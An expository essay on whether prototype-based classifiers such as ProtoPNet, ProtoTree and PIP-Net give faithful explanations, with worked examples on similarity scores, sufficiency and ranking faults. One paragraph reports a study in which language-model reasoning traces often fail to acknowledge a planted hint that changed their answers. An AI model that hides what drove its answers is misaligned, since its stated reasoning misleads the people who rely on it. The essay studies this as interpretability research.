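# Whether prototype and case-based explanations reflect how a model really reasons

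## What these explanations claim, and how a prototype network computes its answer

A case-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output by showing a person one or more examples from the model's training data. Radiologists similarly compare a suspected tumour with images of known tumours. In image recognition, the explanation usually takes the form "this looks like that", which pairs part of the new photograph with part of a training photograph and gives a similarity score. The best-known classifier of this type is the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). Many researchers have since extended its design. In *This looks like what?* (2025), Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues found 53 papers on such part-prototype networks in leading venues between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them about images. Medical researchers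 have tried the networks on X-rays, MRI scans and mammograms, as Nauta and Seifert note in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023).

An exemplar, or case, is a training example that an explanation shows to a person. A prototype is a vector (a list of numbers) that a network learns during training, and the explanation shows it as the training image, or patch of an image, that it stands for. The format is easy to read because everyone knows what it means for two things to look alike. It is much less clear whether the likeness a person sees between the input image and the training image produced the model's output.

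Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, which ProtoPNet labels correctly. The explanation pairs the bird's head with the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from the training set, at a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing with the wing of a bird from the training set, at 4.392. A box marks each part in the new photograph. The weighted scores add up to a total for the species.

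A reader can take three claims from that display: that this head looks like that head (resemblance), that the resemblance lies inside the box and not in the bark or the sky (location), and that the model answered "red-bellied woodpecker" because of the resemblance (cause). Each can be true while another is false. The two heads might look alike to any birdwatcher even though the high score came from the tree trunk behind them. Or the score might enter the total exactly as the display shows, even though a person would see no likeness between the two patches.

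Even when two matched images obviously look alike, the images alone do not show which feature the score depends on. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give the example of a white pelican matched with another white pelican. The score could depend on the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape.

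The causal claim also means different things depending on how the exemplar came into the explanation. In ProtoPNet, the comparison with a prototype is a step in the computation, and a different similarity score would have given a different total. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had counted for more or less in training. An example can have a large influence without resembling the input, and the model does not retrieve it when it produces an answer. A third method searches the training set, after the model has answered, for the items nearest to the input. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it and it plays no part in the decision.

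These relations are easy to confuse because the user sees a training example in every case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them for Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. For any output, the system retrieves the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to the output's own. The paper describes this under the heading "Similarity not causation" and says it does not measure training influence, which would require approximating what the model would have done after retraining. It requires only that the part of the model used to measure similarity also feed the prediction. This requirement is sensible but modest. Deleting a text from the search index would change the explanation without changing the model's output.

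### From photograph to score

ProtoPNet begins with an encoder, a neural network that turns an input into vectors. Chen and colleagues used standard image networks with weights already trained on a large general collection of photographs. The encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each containing 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each of these 49 patch vectors corresponds roughly to one region of the picture. The vectors lie in what is called the latent space, and a prototype is a vector of the same length in that space. For CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species that has become the usual test for these networks, Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, 2,000 in total.

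For each prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to every patch vector and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The score is highest when the patch vector and the prototype coincide, and it falls as they move apart. With ε set at 0.0001, the score is about 9.2 at a squared distance of 0, about 2.4 at 0.1 and about 0.7 at 1, so most of its range covers very short distances. Solving the formula for squared distance with the same ε puts the woodpecker's head, which scored 6.499, at about 0.0014 from its prototype, and the wing, which scored 4.392, at about 0.012. The wing's squared distance is almost nine times the head's, but its score is only a third lower, so a score of 6 does not mean "twice as similar" as a score of 3.

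The network then keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype, which measures how strongly the prototypical part is present somewhere in the picture. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. For each species, the network then multiplies each of the 2,000 maxima by a weight and adds up the products. Finally, it converts the 200 totals into probabilities. With weights of 1, the woodpecker's head and wing would together contribute 10.891 points. Many later networks measure similarity differently but keep this final stage. *Beyond L2* (2026) describes how a linear layer there gives every prototype a weight for every class.

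Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, while the final weights from each prototype stay fixed at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The objective adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong labels. The cluster cost is low when every training image has some patch close to a prototype of its own class, and the separation cost is low when patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. Both terms use class labels alone to determine which patches and prototypes should be close, and no part of the objective measures whether a person would find them similar.

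The second stage, projection, connects the prototypes to pictures. Before projection, a prototype is a point in latent space that need not correspond to any photograph. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class, so the prototype becomes the encoding of a real patch, which the display can show directly. An earlier design by some of the same researchers used a decoder to draw its prototypes, but the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs.

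Moving 2,000 vectors could change some answers. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct after projection if no prototype moves far relative to its distance from the image and the two highest class totals are at least 2m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) apart. Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, limits the movement. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, which is more than two matches as close as the woodpecker's head would add. The guarantee therefore covers only images that the network already classifies by a wide margin. The proof also assumes final weights of exactly 1 and 0.

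In the third stage, the encoder and prototypes stay fixed and only the final weights change. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes other than its own from −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning by exclusion (this must be species A, since it lacks the marks of species B). Elhadri and colleagues describe the final weights as constrained to be positive, but in the original design the penalty only discourages negative weights, so some can remain. If they do, a full account of a decision has to include resemblances that counted against the answer.

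A separate procedure, which does not affect the score, draws the boxes on the pictures. To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues run its training image through the network, stretch the resulting 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, and draw the smallest rectangle around the pixels in the top 5 per cent, about 2,500 of them. A similar stretched map locates the matching part of the new photograph. The boxes rest on the assumption that each cell of the grid depends mainly on the pixels at the corresponding place in the picture, which the encoder's architecture does not guarantee. Other designs can guarantee that a score depends on a particular part of the image. In the classifier of *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), each term in a class total depends only on the image patches credited with it, and the total is the exact sum of those terms. The location claim is therefore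 true by construction for that kind of network, but it needs evidence for ProtoPNet.

According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes without further constraints drift towards the single most discriminative region of the object. Even with ten prototypes for a species, an explanation may therefore list several matches that are in effect the same.

### Trees and scoring sheets

An explanation that draws on 2,000 prototypes is too long to check, and much of the later work tries to shorten it. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced the ProtoTree, a binary decision tree with a prototype at each internal node. At each of these nodes, the network finds the image patch whose vector is nearest to the prototype and measures the distance d between them. It then sends the image right with weight exp(−d)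 and left with the remaining weight. At d = 0.1, about 90 per cent of the weight goes right. Each leaf holds a distribution over the classes, and the output is the average of these distributions, each weighted by the product of the weights along the path to its leaf. After training, the tree can switch to yes-or-no decisions without losing accuracy.

A pruned ProtoTree for CUB-200 has roughly 200 prototypes and makes about eight decisions per image. Its explanations can also include the absence of a feature. In one example, the decisions leading to "Scarlet Tanager" are that the bird has a red chest, has a black wing and lacks a black stripe near the eye. The last step has no counterpart in "this looks like that", because no part of the photograph resembles the exemplar shown.

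*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) addresses the claim of resemblance. It gives the example of a toy dataset of clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A person would expect one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. But networks that learn from class labels, such as ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, can satisfy their training objective with a single prototype for both, which treats a sun and a dog as similar. PIP-Net therefore has a pretraining phase without class labels. The researchers alter a picture in two ways that leave it looking much the same to a person, and train the network to assign corresponding patches in the two versions to the same prototype. A second term in the objective prevents the trivial solution of assigning every patch to one prototype.

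The final layer of PIP-Net works as a scoring sheet. Its weights cannot be negative, and most of them are zero. Each class total is the sum of the presence scores of the relevant prototypes, each multiplied by its weight. If no relevant prototype is present, every total stays near zero and the network can abstain. PIP-Net has one output channel per prototype, where ProtoPNet has a stored vector, so it never compares a new image with the encoding of a particular training patch. The training patches in a PIP-Net explanation illustrate what a channel responds to. The network computes its answer from the channel and not from these patches, so a caption such as "because it looks like this photograph" would overstate their role.

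### The case for building the comparison in

Most of this work cites Rudin's (2018) argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Black-box models were already in use in health care and criminal justice, and many people hoped that separate explanation methods would make them acceptable. In Rudin's view, such methods are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, so it is better to design models that are interpretable in the first place. The technical reason, according to Elhadri and colleagues, is that a post-hoc method only approximates the model and is never perfectly faithful to it. ProtoPNet was meant to avoid this gap, because its explanation consists of quantities that the network actually uses. On cropped bird photographs, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same encoder without a prototype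 layer, and with two of the six encoders it was more accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against accepting the argument at face value. They argue that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified with the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of an input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

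Nauta and Seifert hold the opposite position for part-prototype networks. They argue that the reasoning is correct by design because the model and the explanation are the same function, so only the conversion of prototypes into pictures needs testing. They also acknowledge that the explanation deliberately leaves out all the encoder's calculations. This omission matters more than they allow. The sum over prototypes is exact, and confirming that 6.499 went into it takes no experiment. But the encoder determines which patches end up close together, and it has millions of adjustable weights that the display doesn't describe. The design therefore guarantees a correct statement about distances between vectors, but the explanation is presented to readers as a statement about birds.

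Psychology provides further support. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. They rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. Prototype theories explain this by supposing that people compare a new object with a summary of the category's typical features. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people instead compare it with individual members they remember, and in 1986 Robert Nosofsky turned this idea into a general mathematical model. In his model, the similarity between two objects falls exponentially with the distance between them, and the features a person attends to more count for more in that distance. The probability that the person chooses a category is its members' share of the new object's total similarity to all remembered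 members.

In these terms ProtoPNet's "prototypes" are closer to exemplars, because after projection each one encodes a single patch from a single photograph rather than an average over the species. ProtoTree's routing rule, exp(−d), has the exponential form that Nosofsky used. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) moves further towards exemplar theory with a model that retrieves visually similar examples for each new image instead of generic representatives of the class. PIP-Net is inspired by a different theory, recognition by components, in which people recognise an object by dividing it into parts.

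The psychology makes it reasonable to think that people will understand an explanation by cases, but it gives little support to the claim that a network's cases are the right ones. Nosofsky derived the distances in his model from people's responses, such as which items they mistook for one another. A prototype network learns its distances from class labels, and models' measures of similarity sometimes differ from people's.

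### What it takes for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect "the true reasoning process of the model". A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worst off when it comes with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction, because the persuasiveness hides the fault.

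They conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, even though the highlights do not show what the model relied on.

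In Jacovi and Goldberg's analysis, existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions. The first is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so an explanation method is at fault if it treats them differently. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it gives similar outputs for them, so the explanations should also be similar. The third is that parts of an input contribute independently, so deleting an important part should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all three. They expect any explanation method to fail a strict test somewhere, because explanations simplify, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

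A second paper by the same researchers, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), bears more directly on exemplars. It calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". An explanation can report a true causal chain and still mislead people who take it to describe a different one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask that the chain be accurate and also match what people will understand by it. By this standard, ProtoPNet's claim of resemblance is more than a matter of presentation. People who read "this looks like that" understand a visual likeness, so if the score measures something else, the explanation fails even if the sum is exact.

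Madsen and colleagues make a similar distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness. Their example is an internal model variable labeled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The variable's reported effect on the output may be exactly right even though the label is incomplete. A picture of a woodpecker's head may likewise be an incomplete label for a prototype vector.

How faithful an explanation appears depends heavily on the test used. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that the tests differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They then built a model with four input features and a score of 20. Removing the features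 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign importance values to the four features, and each names its top two.

| Features named | Error in predicting the effect of each removal (lower is better) | Drop in score when only the named features remain (lower is better) | Drop in score after deleting the named features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
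| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation beats the others on one test. These results contain no measurement error, because the model is fully known and the arithmetic is exact. The tests measure different things, and asking whether an explanation is faithful doesn't specify which test to use.

Measures of faithfulness also disagree widely in practice. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures gave opposite results in 48.3 per cent of cases, averaged over four language models answering commonsense questions. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 written reasoning traces from 12 language models. In every case, a planted hint had changed the model's answer, and Young used three methods to judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The methods rated 74.4, 82.6 and 69.7 per cent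 of the traces faithful. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by another. Young attributes the gap to how strict the methods are, since some accept a mention of the hint while the strictest requires the trace to treat it as a reason for the answer.

None of these three studies deals with exemplars, and Shanklin and colleagues expressly exclude tests that retrain the model, but their diagnosis still applies. They argue that an explanation does not specify what it claims, so someone has to decide that before anyone can test it. A pair of matching woodpecker heads might mean that hiding the head would lower the score, that the displayed matches are enough to determine the species (which they may not be), or that the model would have answered differently without the training photograph. Covering the bird's head and running the network again provides evidence about the first reading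 but not the last, which requires a second network trained without the photograph.

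## Mathematical analysis: whether the cases shown are enough to fix the decision

Because ProtoPNet's class totals are exact weighted sums, anyone with all 2,000 similarity scores and the weights could recompute the network's answer by hand. But a user sees only a few of the scores, and the prototypes not shown may have determined the result.

### Why an exact sum proves little

Nearly every image classifier ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. A black-box network's class totals are therefore exact weighted sums too. *MonoQPM* (2026) describes prototype-based and concept-based networks as sharing a "white-box final layer" but differing in what they feed into it. The paper studies a model that counts as inherently interpretable even though some of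 its features mix several meanings, which makes even an exact sum of them hard to understand.

ProtoPNet attaches a training picture to every term of its sum, which seems to set it apart. But Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to rewrite an ordinary network's score as a sum over its training examples. Their theorem applies if training penalises large weights in the last layer, which is common practice, and if it has reached a point where the slope of the training objective with respect to those weights is zero. At that point the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the examples. Each example pulls the weights along its own feature vector, so the weights must themselves be a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. Putting that sum into the last layer gives, for a new input with feature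 vector f:

score = α₁(f₁ · f) + α₂(f₂ · f) + … + αₙ(fₙ · f)

Here fᵢ is the feature vector of training example i, and the dot product fᵢ · f measures similarity. The coefficient αᵢ is 1/(2λn) times the rate at which the loss on example i falls as the example's score rises, where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. An example with a positive coefficient raises the scores of similar inputs, and one with a negative coefficient lowers them.

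Suppose a network has two features and two training examples, with feature vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2) and coefficients 0.5 and −0.2. The weights of the last layer are then 0.5 × (3, 1) − 0.2 × (1, 2) = (1.3, 0.1). The network scores a new input with features (2, 1) by calculating 2 × 1.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.7, without using the training examples. The input's dot products with the training examples are 7 and 4, and 0.5 × 7 − 0.2 × 4 also gives 2.7, but the network does not perform this second calculation.

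The rewritten sum can still be useful. When a network labelled an antelope as a deer, Yeh and colleagues looked up the training images that counted most heavily against the right answer. Many of these showed antelopes together with other animals and were labelled as the other animal. If a network had been trained without the penalty, they refit its last layer to reproduce its original outputs. For a network already trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the sum's outputs and the network's was almost 1.

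*PARIS* (2025) uses the same kind of sum to decide which training examples to discard. It treats removing an example as deleting that example's term, which can be reasonable only if the features stay fixed. A network retrained from scratch without the example could have a different encoder, which might change every term.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger version that needs neither the penalty nor a division between encoder and last layer. At every step of a network's training, the researchers compare the new input with each training example. The similarity score is high if the same small changes to the network's weights would raise the outputs for both. Multiplying each score by its own coefficient and adding up the results reproduces the finished network's output. The proof requires the untrained network to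 give the same output for every input, so the researchers set the final layer's weights to zero before training.

These theorems also cover ordinary black-box networks, so an exact sum over training examples is not enough to make a model's reasoning transparent. ProtoPNet has an advantage over those networks because it compares the input with each prototype while computing its answer. But its sum, like the one in Yeh and colleagues' theorem, starts from vectors that the encoder has already produced. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points out that two inputs can be close together in latent space without sharing any feature that a person could recognise.

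### What a sufficient explanation has to contain

Formal explainable AI, a field that looks for explanations with mathematical guarantees, sets a stricter standard than an exact sum. An abductive explanation is a condition met by the input such that every possible input that meets it gets the same output. For images, the condition is usually a set of pixels, and any picture with the same values at those pixels gets the same label, whatever the rest of it contains. Finding such a set takes a lot of computation, because proving how a neural network responds to every possible picture is in general NP-complete. The sets are also hard to read, because people do not think about birds in terms of pixels.

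Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, moved the condition from pixels to latent space. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the encoder's vectors, such as their similarity to certain prototypes, that guarantees the same label for every image whose vectors fit those facts.

A ProtoPNet explanation lists the prototypes with the highest activations, where a prototype's activation is its highest similarity score anywhere in the image. The list implies that no other prototype has a higher activation than the lowest one listed. Soria and colleagues include this unstated information in their definition of an explanation, which makes their test more favorable to ProtoPNet.

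They illustrate the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. The names in the table are only for the reader's convenience, since training produces unlabeled vectors.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, first photograph | Activation, second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
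| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first photograph, the emperor total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 and the royal total is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the network answers "royal penguin". An explanation limited to one prototype shows the royal beak with its activation of 8, which looks like a good reason for that answer. The second photograph has the same top prototype at the same activation, so it gets the same explanation. But its emperor features are much stronger, so the emperor total is 137 against 115 for royal, and the network answers "emperor penguin".

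Listing the two highest activations is enough to fix the decision. The royal beak is then fixed at 8 and the emperor neck patch at 3, and no other activation can exceed 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the shared plumage are at 3 and the royal crests are at 0. The emperor total is then 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal total is 15 + 80 = 95. The royal penguin always leads by at least 14 points, so every image that fits the two-prototype explanation gets the same label.

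The second prototype on this list is evidence for the emperor penguin and has zero weight for the royal penguin. The explanation includes it because it puts a ceiling of 3 on everything that remains. A person shown the two matches would probably take both as reasons for the answer, and the pictures would not reveal the ceiling that the guarantee depends on. The explanation is sufficient only for a reader who knows the unstated clause and the weights.

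The general method works the same way. Soria and colleagues add prototypes to the list in order of activation. After each addition, they construct the worst case that the list allows for every rival class. They set the activations of prototypes that favour the rival to their upper limits and those of prototypes that favour the predicted class to their lower limits. If the predicted class still has a higher total than every rival, the list is sufficient and the search stops. Because the class totals are linear in the activations, this check needs only arithmetic, not a computationally intensive automated prover.

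### How many prototypes it takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and measured how long an explanation had to be to fix the model's decision.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Average prototypes needed | When the prediction was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
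| Stanford Cars | 90% | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 82% | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200 | 84% | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72% | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A ProtoPNet explanation normally shows about as many prototypes as a class has, which is ten here. A sufficient list, one that fixes the decision, averages fewer than ten prototypes only on MNIST. On CIFAR-100 it contains about nine-tenths of all the prototypes in the network.

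Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading for these models, but the averages alone don't establish this. On Stanford Cars, correct predictions need 12.3 prototypes on average, and a few very long lists could produce that figure even if ten were enough for most photographs. There is more direct evidence for birds in *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, where the ten most activated prototypes were never enough to fix the decision on CUB-200.

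The network in the workshop paper needed 427 prototypes on average and classified 68 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The later one needed 239 and reached 84 per cent. The two networks share an architecture and a dataset, so the length of a sufficient list depends heavily on the outcome of each network's training. Anyone who wants to know whether ten matches are enough has to measure it for the network in use.

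Wrong predictions need longer lists than correct ones on every dataset where the researchers could compare the two. The most likely reason is that a wrong class usually wins by a small margin, so in the worst case the decision could still change until the list leaves almost nothing undetermined. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of the list could warn users that the model is unsure. That would be useful, although the margin between the two highest class totals might give much the same warning with less computation.

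### Which designs need fewer

*Beyond L2*, published by the same group in August 2026, extends the method to other prototype networks. TesNet compares vectors by direction instead of distance. The Gaussian network treats each prototype as a probability distribution with its own width. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches the whole background counts for little. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a sufficient list and, in brackets, their share of the network's prototypes.

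| Network | CUB-200 | Oxford Pets | Oxford Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 18 (2.3%) | 131 (17.0%) | 135 (17.6%) |
| TesNet | 58 (2.9%) | about 16 (4.4%) | 295 (28.9%) |
| ProtoPool | 67 (30.5%) | not trained | not trained |
| Gaussian network | 95 (4.7%) | 63 (17.1%) | 257 (25.2%) |
| ProtoPNet | 314 (15.7%) | 99 (26.6%) | 199 (19.5%) |

On birds, PIP-Net needs far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, at almost the same accuracy (82.7 against 83.9 per cent). *Beyond L2* attributes this to PIP-Net's sparse, non-negative class weights. A prototype with no weight for either of two classes cannot affect the comparison between them, so the explanation can leave it out. But no design consistently needs the fewest prototypes. On pets, PIP-Net needs more than ProtoPNet, and TesNet needs the fewest on pets but the most on flowers.

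The length of the list depends on how it is built as well as on the network. A second method for PIP-Net starts with every prototype that has any weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact total. It then calculates an upper limit on the other classes' scores, using the fact that no PIP-Net activation can exceed 1. This shortens the list from 131 prototypes to 30 on pets, but lengthens it from 2.3 to 28.1 per cent of the prototypes on birds.

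Raw counts also make small networks look better. ProtoPool's 67 prototypes on birds are far fewer than ProtoPNet's 314, but they make up almost a third of all the prototypes ProtoPool has. *Beyond L2* therefore recommends comparing shares. A share is a poor measure of readability, though, since a person still has to read 67 matches. The paper tested the networks without pruning. Pruning, the common practice of deleting or merging prototypes after training, would shorten all the lists.

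PIP-Net comes closest to a short sufficient explanation, with an average of 18 prototypes on birds, but the spread is ±38, so some photographs must need many more. The training pictures it displays only illustrate its channels and play no part in the computation.

### Whether sufficiency asks too much

A list of 239 prototypes does not help a person understand how a network classified a photograph of a bird. In their workshop paper, Soria and colleagues admit that it would be dishonest to call explanations of that size interpretable, but they still rank sufficiency above brevity. If a network can give a different answer while the explanation remains true, something outside the explanation determined the answer. They attribute the length of the explanations partly to the network. Training is supposed to keep images away from the prototypes of other classes, but it can leave a "disorganized"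 latent space in which the classes are poorly separated. No short sufficient explanation then exists, and they think this calls into question whether ProtoPNet is self-explaining at all.

People rarely meet this standard themselves. A birdwatcher who says "royal penguin, because of the beak" is naming the feature that counted most and taking the rest for granted. The birdwatcher does not mean that any bird with that beak must be a royal penguin.

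The counts also rest on worst cases that may never occur. With only the royal beak listed, the worst case puts both emperor features at 8 and the royal crests at 0. The method does not test whether any photograph could produce that combination. If a list fails the check, some set of activations consistent with it would change the label, but there may be no image with those activations. The workshop paper ignores this difference when it concludes that, for its network, some images match the usual explanations but get another label.

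Soria and colleagues' other methods use the geometry of latent space to remove some of the impossible combinations. The positions of the prototypes are known, so an image patch's distance to one prototype limits its distance to all the others. If a patch lies 0.1 from prototype A, and A lies 1 from prototype B, the patch must lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from B. ProtoPNet's formula then gives a similarity to B between about 0.6 and 0.8, so the explanation need not include B. On CIFAR-10, where the encoder produces one patch per image, this cuts the average list from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7, because most of the original list was there to exclude combinations that the geometry already rules out.

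The saving does not carry over to detailed photographs. With 49 patches per image, the explanation has to list pairs of patches and prototypes, and it averages 10,653 pairs on CUB-200. Correct predictions need 671 pairs, while wrong ones need all 98,000, which is every comparison the network made. A tighter method, which locates each patch where the spheres around several prototypes intersect, did not finish within its two-day limit on these images.

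Another way to shorten explanations is to weaken the guarantee. Yeh and colleagues mention Anchors, which finds features that are enough to keep the prediction the same, but only among inputs similar to the original. *Beyond L2* cites pixel-based methods that consider only images within a chosen distance of the original, which can make explanations as short as desired. The length then depends on that distance, which a user would have to know to understand what the explanation guarantees.

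Short sufficient explanations are possible without any such restriction. A ProtoTree that makes yes-or-no decisions sends every image with the same eight or so answers to the same leaf, so the path determines the label. An explanation could also report the net effect of everything it leaves out. In the first penguin photograph, the royal penguin leads the emperor by 68 points. The royal beak adds 80 points to that lead and the royal crests add 30, while the emperor neck patch subtracts 30, the emperor beak 10 and the shared plumage 2. An explanation could show the royal beak and add that everything else together reduced the lead by 12 points, which is enough to give the exact lead. However, that net effect would be a number without a case to illustrate it, and with 200 species the explanation would have to report one for each of the 199 rivals, or at least the closest few.

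Sufficiency is the right test if people will treat the matches as a rule and expect the same matches to bring the same label next time. It is too strict for an explanation meant only to show the largest contributions. "This is a royal penguin because this looks like that" encourages people to read the matches as a rule, but for most of these networks, only the claim about the largest contributions is defensible.

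A sufficient list also doesn't show whether the encoder represents the image properly. The workshop paper acknowledges that its explanations carry an implicit clause, "under the assumption that" it does. If two photographs had nothing visible in common but the encoder gave them the same vectors, both would satisfy the same explanation and get the same label. The guarantee would still hold even though the claim of resemblance was false.

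### Two faults in prototype language classifiers

The penguin network at least lists its highest activations correctly, and each of its prototypes is the encoding of a real training patch. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that some text classifiers fail on these more basic points. These classifiers work much like ProtoPNet. A language model turns a text into a single vector, the classifier measures how close that vector is to each prototype, and in most designs a linear layer converts these closeness scores into class totals. The explanation shows training texts that stand for the most influential prototypes. Researchers have used such classifiers to detect propaganda and to predict diagnoses from clinical notes, among other tasks.

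The first fault is in how the classifiers display a prototype. They omit ProtoPNet's projection step, leave each prototype as it was after training, and show the training text whose encoding is nearest. They don't use that text's encoding to compute the answer. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and the encoding of its displayed text in two of the designs, Proto-lm and ProtoTex, using one dataset of graded sentiment and one of cancer research. The distance was above zero for every prototype. This proves a mismatch, but a small distance might make little practical difference, and the researchers say no existing measure of faithfulness applies to whole training examples.

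An earlier evaluation, in the paper that introduced Proto-lm, missed this problem. It tested the model's faithfulness by removing prototypes from the last layer and recording how the predictions changed. The results show that the prototype vectors affect the output, but they provide no evidence about the displayed texts, because the experiment did not use those texts' encodings.

The second fault is that Proto-lm and ProtoTex choose the most influential prototype by closeness alone, although the class total depends on closeness multiplied by a weight. A nearby prototype with a tiny weight can therefore appear at the top of the explanation while a more distant one with a large weight decides the answer. Koulogeorge and colleagues did not test image classifiers, and they say they know of no unfaithful prototype networks in computer vision. But the penguin example has the same fault if its prototypes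 are ranked by activation. For the first photograph, the emperor neck patch comes second although it adds nothing to the royal penguin's total, while the royal crests come third and add 30 points.

The proposed fix, Faithful Alignment, has two parts. After training, Faithful Projection moves each prototype onto the nearest training encoding, so that the vector used in the computation is the encoding of the displayed text. Faithful Retrieval ranks prototypes by their similarity to the input times their weight for the predicted class. It also removes negative weights, because with them a classifier may choose a class mainly by ruling out the others, so that no single prototype stands out as the reason.

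The new ranking is better than ranking by closeness alone, but it is still partly arbitrary. Predictions depend only on the differences between class totals, so adding the same amount to a prototype's weights for every class never changes a prediction. Suppose the weights of the emperor neck patch rise by 40 for both penguins, to 50 for the emperor and 40 for the royal. All the weights are still non-negative, and the totals for the first photograph become 167 for the emperor and 235 for the royal, which still leads by 68 points. But the neck patch now contributes 120 points to the royal total and the royal beak only 80, so an emperor feature would rank as the main reason for answering "royal penguin". Ranking prototypes by their contribution to the lead over a particular rival avoids this problem.

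Koulogeorge and colleagues describe ProtoTex's similarity measure as the raw distance between text and prototype, which grows as the two become less alike. If their repaired version uses that measure unchanged, a prototype with a positive weight adds most to a class total when the text is far from it. The top training text in the explanation could then be one that the input does not resemble.

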